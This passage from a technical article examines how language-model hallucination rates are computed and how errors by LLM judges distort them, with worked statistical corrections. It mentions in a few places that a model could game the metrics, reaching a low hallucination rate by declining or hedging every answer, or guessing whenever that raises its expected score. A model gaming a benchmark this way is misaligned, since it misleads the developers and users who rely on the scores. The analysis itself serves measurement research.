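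If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the test has three measures:

- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, so it excludes correct answers from both the count and the total.

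According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting has the highest net score on the current version of the benchmark, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model answered about 12% of all questions wrong. The hallucination rate divides that 12% by the 21% of questions the model didn't answer correctly, which gives about 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the exact rate could be from 51% to 63%.

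More detailed figures for two earlier models confirm the arithmetic. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. These can't be shares of the same total, since they add up to about 140%. The model failed to get 32.8% of questions right, and 72.6% of that is 23.8% of all questions. Subtracting this from the accuracy gives a net score of 43.4. Fable 5, with an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, was wrong on 22.0% of all questions, also giving a net score of 43.4. This matches Artificial Analysis's description of the two models' net scores as level.

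Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, which is enough to calculate its rate with several denominators.

| What a reader might want to know | Calculation | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the model wrong? | wrong ÷ all questions | 24% |
| When it answers, how often is it wrong? | wrong ÷ attempted questions | 25% |
| How often does it fail to give a fully correct answer? | everything except correct ÷ all questions | 33% |
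| When it fails to give a correct answer, how often is it wrong? | wrong ÷ everything except correct | 73% |

The first two figures are useful to someone who plans to rely on the answers. The second has the same denominator as the rates from Vectara and HalluLens. The last figure shows how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, which matters to developers whose software looks up a question whenever the model responds that it doesn't know. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with a low rate on this last measure may suit such software even when their accuracy is poor.

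The last figure is a poor measure of how many false statements a model makes. In Jackson and colleagues' results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions. Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate of 73% but was wrong on only slightly more questions, 24%, and it gave about four times as many right answers.

The rate can also rise when a model improves. A model that gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 30 has a hallucination rate of 40% (20 wrong answers out of the 50 questions it didn't get right). If it learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it still makes the same 20 mistakes, but its rate rises to 67% (20 out of 30).

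A rising rate can also mean that a model guesses more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5's net score was 7 points higher than its predecessor's, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. The article attributes the increase to the model answering more often when uncertain. Readers need the accuracy and the overall share of wrong answers to tell the two explanations apart.

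Adding questions that every model answers correctly doesn't lower the AA-Omniscience rate, which is an advantage of excluding correct answers from the denominator. For version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to separate the models. This lowered most models' net scores. Removing a question that a model answers correctly raises the model's overall share of wrong answers but doesn't change its hallucination rate.

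Published descriptions of the rate treat partial answers differently. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), described the rate as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions, which leaves partial answers out. The company's post about Fable 5.1 described it as the share of questions the model attempted, out of those it did not answer correctly, which would put partial answers in the numerator. Only about 2% of Fable 5.1's answers were partially correct, but its rate would be 78% by the first description, 80% by the second and 73% by the formula.

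### What a model gains by declining

How a benchmark treats abstentions matters partly because developers train models to score well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks encourage guessing. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than an abstention. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

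The AA-Omniscience net score adds a point for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong answer. If a model has probability *q* of being right, answering earns *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 points on average and declining earns none, so answering raises its expected score only if *q* is above 50%. This removes the reward for wild guesses, but a model that maximized its expected score would still answer questions it had a 51% chance of getting right, and it would get nearly half of them wrong.

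Judging models only by their hallucination rate would create the opposite incentive, because a model that declines every question has a rate of 0%. A low rate does not always mean that a model is knowledgeable. In the v1.1 results, two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%, probably because it declines most of the questions.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the net score has a milder form of this problem. A model that declined everything would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested, though the lowest attempt rate among those models was 42%. Artificial Analysis now uses accuracy and the hallucination rate as separate components in its overall ranking of models, with accuracy given twice the weight. A model that declined everything would still earn a third of the points available from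 this test.

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that all such schemes grade only the answer a model finally gives. Suppose two models each choose "Canberra" as the capital of Australia with a probability of 60%. The first puts the remaining 40% on "Sydney" and the second on "I don't know". Their graded answers may be identical, but the first model is more likely to mislead someone who asks again. Burns proposes a score based on the probabilities of all the possible answers, which penalises probability placed on "I don't know" less than probability placed on a wrong answer. A tester would need access to those probabilities or would have to estimate them by asking the same question many times.

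### Refusals and undecided verdicts

A model may also decline for reasons unrelated to what it knows. Claude Fable 5's safety system passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Artificial Analysis reported in June 2026 that this happened on 9% of AA-Omniscience questions. Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers, so Fable 5's published rate partly reflects Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that another evaluator, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one with the substitute answers and one with every refusal counted as a failure. On AA-Omniscience, treating the same refusals as unattempted questions would give a third result, with no wrong answers on that 9%.

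Evaluators must also choose whether to count vague or limited answers as hallucinations. Helmholtz HZI's *Score Calculation* describes a test in which 57 models responded to 200 invented species names, so the best response was to say that the species was unknown. The models' hallucination rates ranged from 0% to about 65% when only moderate or extensive hallucinations counted, and from 0.5% to 92% when limited answers also counted as partial hallucinations.

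An LLM judge may also fail to reach a clear verdict. *The Scoring Problem in Multi-Model LLM Benchmarks* (2026) compares different ways of treating abstentions, policy refusals and ambiguous verdicts. Five models each answered 790 questions from TruthfulQA. The overall hallucination rate for the same 3,950 responses ranged from 8.9% to 31.3%, depending on the treatment of these cases.

The ambiguous verdicts appear to account for the whole difference. The judge was undecided on 22.4% of the responses, which is exactly the gap between 8.9% and 31.3%. The low figure therefore counts every undecided case as sound, while the high figure counts them all as hallucinations. Excluding the undecided cases would give 8.9 out of 77.6, or about 11.5%.

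To find out which treatment was most accurate, three annotators reviewed 100 of the roughly 885 ambiguous responses and labelled 77% as hallucinations that the judge had missed. Applying that share to all the ambiguous responses adds about 17 percentage points to the 8.9% and gives 26.1%, which the preprint calls the ground-truth rate. This is strong evidence against counting ambiguous responses as sound, which would understate the rate by a factor of three. But "ground truth" is too strong a term, because the sample leaves an uncertainty of around two percentage points either way and the calculation assumes that the judge's clear verdicts are correct.

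The choice also affects some models much more than others. The judge was undecided on 34% of responses from Llama 70B, an open-weight model, and 12.5% of those from Claude Sonnet. A second judge, itself a Claude model, was undecided less often, on 13.7% of all responses. GPT-4o's hallucination rate ranged from 7.2% to 27.8% across the six combinations of two judges and three scoring rules, while Llama 70B's ranged from 9.8% to 43.8%. The ranking of the five models changed five times across the six combinations.

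TruthfulQA may be an unusually hard case, since its questions often invite long, qualified answers that are difficult to classify. On tests with short, exact answers, a judge should be undecided less often, so the scoring rule should matter less. A tester can easily check this by reporting the number of undecided verdicts alongside the rate. Readers can then calculate the rate with all undecided answers counted as hallucinations and with none counted.

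### Wrong answers with a hedge

HalluScore, the other dataset that Alansari and colleagues used, contains 14,059 responses by 17 models to Arabic questions that tend to provoke hallucinations. Annotators labelled a response as hallucinated if it presented a fabricated or unsupported claim as fact. They treated an incorrect response as an ordinary error, not a hallucination, if it expressed uncertainty or hesitation or admitted insufficient knowledge.

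One sample question from the competition asks in which year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, but he graduated from the University of Damascus, in 1945. A model replied "In the year 1945", which is labeled "hallucinated" because it accepts the false premise. The HalluScore rule would count "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1945" as an error. The HalluTruthQA rule has no exception for hedging, so that response would presumably count as hallucinated there too. AA-Omniscience would probably mark a hedged wrong answer as incorrect, since it uses "not attempted" only for responses that give no answer.

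The HalluScore annotators applied their rule very consistently, with kappas between 0.94 and 0.98 for the 17 models, so the difference between the two datasets comes from their rules rather than careless labelling. This difference may have affected the competition, which trained detectors on a mixture of both datasets but tested them on HalluScore alone. The winning system's score for ranking hallucinated responses above sound ones fell from 94 in development to 77 in the test (50 is chance). Alansari and colleagues attribute such drops largely to HalluScore's harder questions, but some of the detectors' mistakes could be hedged errors that HalluTruthQA would have labelled as hallucinations.

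Exempting hedged answers makes sense if the harm of a hallucination lies in its false confidence, since a reader who sees "I'm not sure" has a reason to check. Norman and colleagues include this exemption in their definition. But a model that opened every answer with "I may be wrong" could then reach a rate of zero without getting any more questions right. Reporting the number of hedged errors separately would expose this. Also reporting the number of hedged correct answers would show whether the model hedges mainly when it is wrong.

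## What judge errors do to a rate, and how to correct for them

Even a judge that reaches a clear verdict on every answer is sometimes wrong. The reported rate falls when the judge misses hallucinations and rises when it flags sound answers. These errors rarely cancel out, and their effect depends on how common hallucinations are. A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct the reported rate, but a small mistake in those error rates can make the corrected figure less accurate than the original.

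### From the true rate to the reported rate

Let *r* be the true hallucination rate. The judge flags a share of the hallucinated answers equal to its sensitivity, and a share of the sound answers equal to one minus its specificity, so

reported rate = *r* × sensitivity + (1 − *r*) × (1 − specificity).

If a model hallucinates in 30 of 1,000 answers, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 27 of those 30, but also 97 of the 970 sound answers. The judge reports a rate of 12.4%, about four times the true 3%. If the model hallucinates in 300 of 1,000 answers, the same judge flags 270 of the 300 and 70 of the 700 sound answers, so it reports 34% when the true rate is 30%.

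| True rate | Reported rate | False alarms as a share of all flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 92% |
| 3% | 12.4% | 78% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 30% | 34% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |

With this judge, a tenfold difference between two models' true hallucination rates (3% and 30%) becomes a less than threefold difference in their reported rates. When hallucinations are rare, most of the answers it flags are false alarms, because there are far more sound answers to flag by mistake. Even a model that never hallucinated would have a reported rate of 10%.

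If a judge has the same error rate on hallucinations and sound answers, its two kinds of error cancel at a true hallucination rate of 50%, and above that it understates the rate. That point changes with the judge's error rates. A formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 25% for a judge that catches 70% of hallucinations and clears 90% of sound answers.

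Judge errors distort differences in percentage points less than they distort ratios. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the reported difference is the true difference multiplied by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. Here J is 0.8, so a true gap of 27 points becomes 21.6, and the better model still has the lower reported rate.

### Working backwards

Solving the equation for *r* gives

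*r* = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. For the reported 12.4%, it gives the true rate of (0.124 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.03, or 3%.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity estimate. If the tester puts the judge's specificity at 88% instead of 90%, the corrected rate is about 0.5%, and at 92% it is 5.4%. At 87% the formula gives a negative number. Errors of the same size in sensitivity hardly matter, since 88% and 92% both give about 3%.

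The tester has to estimate specificity by having people label a sample of answers and counting how many of the sound ones the judge flags. Estimating a specificity of about 90% to within two points, at 95% confidence, takes about 860 sound answers. With only 100, the margin is about six points, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from 0% to about 10%. Running the judge on more unlabelled answers can't reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the human-labelled sample.

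Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for chance variation in both the large judge-labelled set and the small human-labelled one. In their simulations with 200 human labels, this interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals based on raw judge scores almost never did, except at a few true values. They also suggest a rule for dividing the labelling effort, which would assign about seven in every eight labels to sound answers in the 12.4% example.

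In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. The case is unusually easy because its figures imply that every answer is wrong, which cuts the interval off at 100%. With the same judge and a true error rate of two thirds, 200 labels would give an interval about 21 points wide.

Anyone who pays for human labels could also skip the judge and report the rate from those labels alone, which is often better when hallucinations are rare. At a true rate of 3%, labelling 200 random answers gives a margin of about 2.4 points, roughly what the correction achieves with 860 labelled sound answers. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity beats human labels alone only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 3%, sensitivity and specificity would both have to exceed about 97%.

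In a comparison with human votes on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' replies, none of seven LLM judges was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than one based on human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### Correcting from a random sample

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects a hallucination rate without estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the outputs under test, and the tester subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from the judge's rate on the rest. Suppose a judge flags 12.4% of 9,500 answers, and people label another 500. In those 500, the judge flags 63 (12.6%) and people find 16 hallucinations (3.2%), so the judge overstates the rate by 9.4 points. The corrected rate is 12.4 − 9.4 = 3.0%.

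A refinement called PPI++ controls how much weight the judge gets:

corrected rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the sample).

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The tester chooses the λ that minimizes the uncertainty, so a poor judge gets little weight. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that, in large samples, PPI is always at least as precise as the Rogan–Gladen correction and that no method can improve on PPI++ for yes-or-no labels. Their formulas give these 95% margins for the judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity, with 500 human labels and 9,500 judge-only ones:

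| Method | True rate 3% | True rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.5 points | ±4.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±3.4 points | ±3.5 points |
| PPI | ±2.7 points | ±2.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.4 points | ±2.6 points |

When the true rate is 30%, all three corrections improve on human labels alone, but at 3% two of them do worse and PPI++ barely helps. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses the benefit as an effective sample size, which depends on the squared correlation between judge and human labels. In this example, the squared correlation is 0.60 at a 30% rate, which gives the 500 human labels an effective sample size of about 1,160. At 3%, it is 0.17, and the effective sample size is about 600. Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. A judge that is useful for testing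 a model that often hallucinates can therefore be nearly useless for testing one that rarely does.

Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals, using 10% of the 414 to 494 votes in each comparison as the labelled sample. The 90% intervals for Claude's share of wins were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, covering most of the possible range from 0% to 100%, and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. The 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given intervals about 25 points wide, so these judges, some not much better than chance, added little or nothing.

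Some testers only need to show that a rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit into the rate the judge would report if the true rate were exactly at the limit, then subtract a safety margin for uncertainty about the judge. For a limit of 5% and the judge in the running example, the converted limit is 14%. If the tester knew the judge's error rates exactly, the threshold after the margin would be about 13.4%, and a reported 12.4% on 10,000 answers would pass easily. If the tester estimated the error rates from 1,000 human labels (30 hallucinated and 970 sound), the threshold would be about 12.3%, and the model would narrowly fail. Yet the model would pass a direct test on those 1,000 labels, which show a 3% hallucination rate.

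Feng and colleagues use the term "oracle gap" for the performance a method loses by having to estimate the judge's errors, and they found this gap in every practical method they tested. Their own test was less powerful than the PPI methods, but they argue that its explicit error rates help a tester choose between judges.

### When a correction makes the rate worse

The Rogan–Gladen correction in principle lets a tester measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them for every model, even if the models hallucinate at very different rates. This works only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model.

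Small differences in a judge's specificity between models can badly distort the corrected rates. Suppose two models both hallucinate in 3% of their answers, and the judge's specificity is 88% on the first model's answers and 92% on the second's, perhaps because the first model's style leads to more false positives. If its sensitivity is 90% on both, the judge will flag 14.3% of the first model's answers and 10.5% of the second's. A tester who corrects both rates using the average specificity of 90% will get 5.4% and 0.6%, a ninefold difference between models that hallucinate equally often.

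Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this problem, though with exam answers instead of hallucinations. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, was far better at grading Qwen (J of 0.38) than Gemma (0.09), and its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

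Giving each model its own Rogan–Gladen correction removed the confident mistake but left an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true lead of 4.8. Fiedler recommends that testers publish the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and treat a large difference in J between models as a strong warning against sharing a correction. Sharing a correction can also mislead when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost level and the difference in J could have been due to chance, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear but false lead.

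Errors in judging hallucinations also cluster by model and setting. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compares an automatic detector of made-up numbers with human labels on 50 outputs. On one check, six of the seven false alarms came from the base model, which had copied figures correctly but in formats the detector mishandled, such as "$X million". On another check, 32 of the 34 misses came from one group of test conditions. An average error rate for this detector would be wrong for almost every subset of the outputs.

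The most direct test of correcting for judge errors on hallucination labels is in Godbole and Jia (2025), *Verify with Caution*, which used RAGTruth's human labels and a trained detector, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. They measured the detector's error rates on one of the six models, used them to correct the rates of the other five, and repeated this for each model in turn. They also tried a simpler method, which sets the detector's threshold to give the right rate for the first model and uses the same threshold for the other five. The table shows the average error in the final hallucination rates, in percentage points.

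| Material | No correction | Rogan–Gladen formula | Adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Business descriptions | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The formula made the rates less accurate on three of the four kinds of material. It increased the error most when it was calibrated on GPT-3.5, the model that hallucinated least. In that case, the average error on the CNN/Daily Mail summaries rose from 4.5 to 65.6 points. GPT-3.5 had produced so few hallucinations that the estimate of how often the detector caught them was unreliable, and the formula divides by a number that depends on that estimate. Godbole and Jia advise against calibrating on the model with the fewest errors. This advice is hard to follow when testing the best current models, because their hallucinations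 are the hardest to collect.

The adjusted threshold did better on all four, but it requires a judge that returns a score, so it can't be used with an LLM judge that returns only a label. Setting the threshold to maximize balanced accuracy made the average error worse on every kind of material.

A correction can also fail because the human-labelled sample comes from other data. PPI is particularly vulnerable when the true rate in that sample differs from the rate in the outputs under test. If the tester had calibrated the running example's judge on material with a 30% hallucination rate, the judge would have overstated the rate there by only 4 points. Subtracting 4 points from the judge's 12.4% gives 8.4%, nearly three times the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 3%, and Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. But their argument holds only if sensitivity and specificity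 stay the same on the new data, and Godbole and Jia found that both varied widely across 14 datasets. The safest sample is a random one from the outputs under test, with enough answers from each model. Arawjo suggests at least 30 human labels per model or condition, and warns testers not to use those labels to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would then look more accurate than it is.

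Correcting for judge errors moves the rate towards whatever the human labels measure. A judge that accepts reasonable inferences has low sensitivity when measured against RAGTruth's strict labels, so the correction will raise its hallucination rates. This is an improvement if the tester wants a strict faithfulness rate, but if the tester wants to know how often a model's output is false, the correction replaces a suitable criterion with an unsuitable one, and the confidence interval won't show the problem.

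### Why high agreement doesn't guarantee a correct rate

Testers often report how well a judge agrees with people and then use its raw rates. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) was an early warning against this. It tested 13 judges, including two simple text-matching rules, on nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. The answers were easy to mark, and human markers agreed with one another almost perfectly. Yet judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers could still give a model a score more than 10 points from the human one. Even the best judges were off by up to 5 points.

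A judge's agreement with human labels depends on its total number of errors, but the error in its reported rate depends on the difference between false alarms and misses. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are hallucinated. A judge that misses 6 of them and makes no other mistakes agrees with the human labels on 94 answers (Cohen's kappa 0.85) but reports a rate of 24%. A judge that misses 7 and wrongly flags 7 others agrees on only 86 answers (kappa 0.67) but reports the correct rate of 30%.

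On a single set of answers, the judge's hallucination rate can't differ from the human rate by more than the share of answers on which the two disagree. Thakur and colleagues found gaps of over 10 points alongside 90% agreement, presumably because they averaged each judge's agreement over nine models but measured each gap on a single model. When hallucinations are rare, the limit is too loose to be useful. The judge in the running example agrees with people on 90% of answers but turns a 3% hallucination rate into 12.4%.

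Balanced accuracy has the same weakness. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested judges on 2,675 RAGTruth responses, 943 (35%) of them hallucinated. Three of the judges had almost identical balanced accuracy, between 82.5% and 82.7%. Two were decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of verdicts, and the third was the general-purpose model GPT-6 Sol. Their error rates imply that they would report very different hallucination rates, both for these responses and for a model with a true rate of 3%.

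| Judge | Reported rate when the true rate is 35% | Reported rate when the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 26% | 5% |
| jev | 37% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 52% | 31% |

The last column assumes that each judge's error rates would be the same on the better model. Perplexity Decider misses nearly a third of hallucinations but rarely raises a false alarm, so its estimate is the closest of the three to the true rate when hallucinations are rare. When the true rate is 35%, jev's estimate is closest because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out.

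Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) nevertheless argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that balanced accuracy is the right measure for choosing a judge. They have a good case when the goal is to compare models. Balanced accuracy is (1 + J) / 2, and the reported difference between two models is J times the true difference, as long as the judge has the same error rates on both. A judge can therefore be good at ranking models and poor at estimating their rates. Thakur and colleagues found an extreme example, a rule that marks an answer correct if it contains the reference text. Its agreement with people was mediocre, but it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did.

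Comparisons fail when the judge favours one side, which can happen even when agreement is high. Arawjo simulated experiments in which two conditions were equally good but the judge was biased. A standard significance test should find a false difference 5% of the time, but with yes-or-no scores from a judge whose kappa was 0.81, it found one in about 37% of cases. With ratings on a scale, the risk of a false difference was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually describe as almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one condition looks statistically significant.

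## Experiments that change only the judge's instructions

A judge's error rates depend on what the tester tells it to look for. Valjakka and colleagues measured this effect by changing the judge's prompt while keeping the answers fixed. A human annotator flagged 51% of the 300 answers that Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave to general questions. LLM judges flagged between 13% and 99% of the same answers, depending on the judge and the prompt.

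### Seven judges and two criteria

Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered the same 300 questions, and the annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers: OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and the small open models Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The last two had also written some of the answers.

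Each judge used two main prompts. Under the faithfulness prompt, the judge can't use outside knowledge and counts any claim that the reference answer doesn't support as a hallucination. Under the factual prompt, the judge counts only contradictions and false details, using a short decision tree. If the answer matches the reference, the judge flags it only if it adds something false. If it doesn't match, the judge flags it if its main claim conflicts with the reference and clears it if it refuses or expresses uncertainty. In the remaining cases, the judge flags the answer only if it contains a specific false detail.

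Valjakka and colleagues report each judge's bias, meaning the hallucination rate it finds minus the human rate. Adding the human rate back gives the rate a tester using that judge would have published. The table lists the resulting rates for Mistral-7B, along with Cohen's kappa for each judge's agreement with the annotator.

| Judge | Rate, faithfulness prompt | Kappa | Rate, factual prompt | Kappa |
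|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 0.02 | 58.7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89.3% | 0.19 | 53.7% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.7% | 0.39 | 46.3% | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | 0.69 | 52.3% | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 0.21 | 45.0% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.0% | 0.38 | 35.7% | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.3% | 0.28 | 12.7% | 0.22 |
| Human annotator | | | 51.0% | |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 answers, including every hallucination and 144 of the 147 answers that the annotator considered sound. Its sensitivity and specificity add up to just over 100%, so the Rogan–Gladen correction would be useless here. With the factual prompt, it flagged 58.7% of the answers, and its agreement with the annotator, measured by kappa, rose from almost zero to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7's results hardly changed between the two prompts.

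Llama-3-8B had the opposite problem. With the factual prompt, it wrongly flagged only two of Mistral-7B's sound answers but missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations. It was the only judge whose agreement with the annotator fell, both on Mistral-7B's answers and on its own.

Mistral-7B's answers produced the most extreme rates, but changing the judge's prompt had a large effect for the other models too. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the rate fell from 81.0% to 47.0% for Llama-3-8B (the annotator's rate was 44.7%) and from 79.3% to 37.7% for Gemma-2-9B (the annotator's was 38.0%).

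The ranking of the three answering models was more stable than their hallucination rates. The annotator found the fewest hallucinations in Gemma-2-9B's answers and the most in Mistral-7B's. The OpenAI and Anthropic judges all reproduced this order with both prompts, but not the gaps between the models. The annotator's rate for Llama-3-8B was 6.7 points above Gemma-2-9B's and 6.3 points below Mistral-7B's. With GPT-5.4 as the judge and the faithfulness prompt, those gaps were 1.7 and 18 points.

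None of the three small judges reproduced the order with the factual prompt, and Llama-3-8B reversed it, ranking Mistral-7B as the most reliable model. Three models are also too few for a demanding test of rankings. Even a good judge can't rank models fairly if it uses different prompts for them. GPT-5.4 gave Gemma-2-9B a hallucination rate of 79.3% with the faithfulness prompt and Mistral-7B a rate of 58.7% with the factual prompt, so comparing those two figures would rank Gemma-2-9B, the best of the three models, below Mistral-7B, the worst.

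The older automatic judges did no better. Valjakka and colleagues tuned ROUGE-L's threshold to the human labels separately for each answering model, but ROUGE-L still flagged only 28.0% of Mistral-7B's answers, with a kappa of 0.39. The tuned thresholds were low, between 0.03 and 0.07, because a long answer shares few words with a short reference. The usual threshold of 0.3 or 0.5 would have flagged at least as many answers, and probably far more.

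The strict entailment model gave all three answering models hallucination rates between 95.3% and 96.3%, so a 13-point difference between the best and worst models shrank to one point. Its kappa for Mistral-7B's answers was 0.05. BERTScore's rate for Llama-3-8B was 44.3%, close to the annotator's 44.7%, but only because 50 false alarms and 51 misses nearly cancelled out.

### Separating the criterion from the format

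The factual prompt is much longer than the faithfulness prompt, so the improvement might come from better instructions rather than the criterion. To test this, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a long faithfulness prompt, with rules and a decision tree like those in the factual prompt, and a short factual prompt without them. GPT-5-mini then labelled all 900 answers with all four prompts in a single shuffled run. The human rate for these answers was 44.6%.

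| Criterion | Format | Hallucination rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Short | 72.7% | 0.41 |
| Faithfulness | Long | 78.1% | 0.31 |
| Factual correctness | Short | 43.8% | 0.71 |
| Factual correctness | Long | 44.1% | 0.74 |

The criterion affected the labels far more than the prompt's length did. Switching from faithfulness to factual correctness changed 266 of the 900 labels in the short format and 308 in the long one. The published totals imply that all but four of these 574 changes were from flagged to cleared. Lengthening the factual prompt changed only 39 labels, and these nearly cancelled out, with 21 answers newly flagged and 18 newly cleared.

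Lengthening the faithfulness prompt had a larger effect. It changed 89 labels, mostly from cleared to flagged, and reduced agreement with the annotator. But the annotator was labelling factual correctness, so a judge that applied the faithfulness rule more thoroughly would agree with those labels less often. The drop in agreement therefore doesn't show that the long prompt made GPT-5-mini a worse judge of faithfulness.

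Chance variation between runs can't explain the effect of the criterion either. This experiment repeated the two original prompts, and GPT-5-mini's rates for each answering model were within three points of those in the first run.

A third version of the factual prompt added a rule for questions whose reference answer is something like "unknown". It changed the OpenAI and Anthropic judges' rates by at most 2.7 points, but Gemma-2-9B's rates rose by 6 to 7 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 8 to 14. Small judges may therefore be sensitive to prompt changes that leave the main criterion alone.

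### Removing true additions

If the faithfulness prompt causes false alarms by penalizing true additions, deleting those additions should reduce the false alarms. Valjakka and colleagues took 140 answers that both of their human annotators had labelled as sound. GPT-5.6 Sol cut each answer down to its core only by deleting words. Human checkers rejected two of the shortened answers because they had lost the core. The average length of the other 138 fell from 48 words to 16.

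GPT-5-mini then judged the full and shortened versions with the original faithfulness prompt. It flagged 73 of the full answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). It cleared the shortened versions of 45 answers it had flagged in full, and flagged the shortened versions of four it had cleared in full. For example, one question asked which city the River Yarra flows through. The full answer gave Melbourne and added that it is the capital of Victoria. GPT-5-mini flagged this answer but cleared the shortened one.

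This is good evidence that true additions cause many of the false alarms, but the experiment doesn't completely isolate their effect. The checkers confirmed that the core answer had survived but didn't confirm that every addition was gone, so leftover additions could explain some of the 32 remaining flags. Some of the improvement may also come from the text being shorter. Even with the factual prompt, the three judges that best matched the annotator still disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens and 18–19% of complete answers of at least 96 tokens. Deleting an equal amount of text at random would have helped separate the two effects, though it would also have damaged many answers.

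### Why judge capability did not predict bias

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were the two most capable judges, but with the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 had the largest bias and Claude Opus 4.7 had the smallest. Across all 900 answers, GPT-5.4 flagged 86.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 49.1%. Among the OpenAI judges, bias increased with capability, with GPT-5-nano flagging 58.1% and GPT-5-mini 71.2%.

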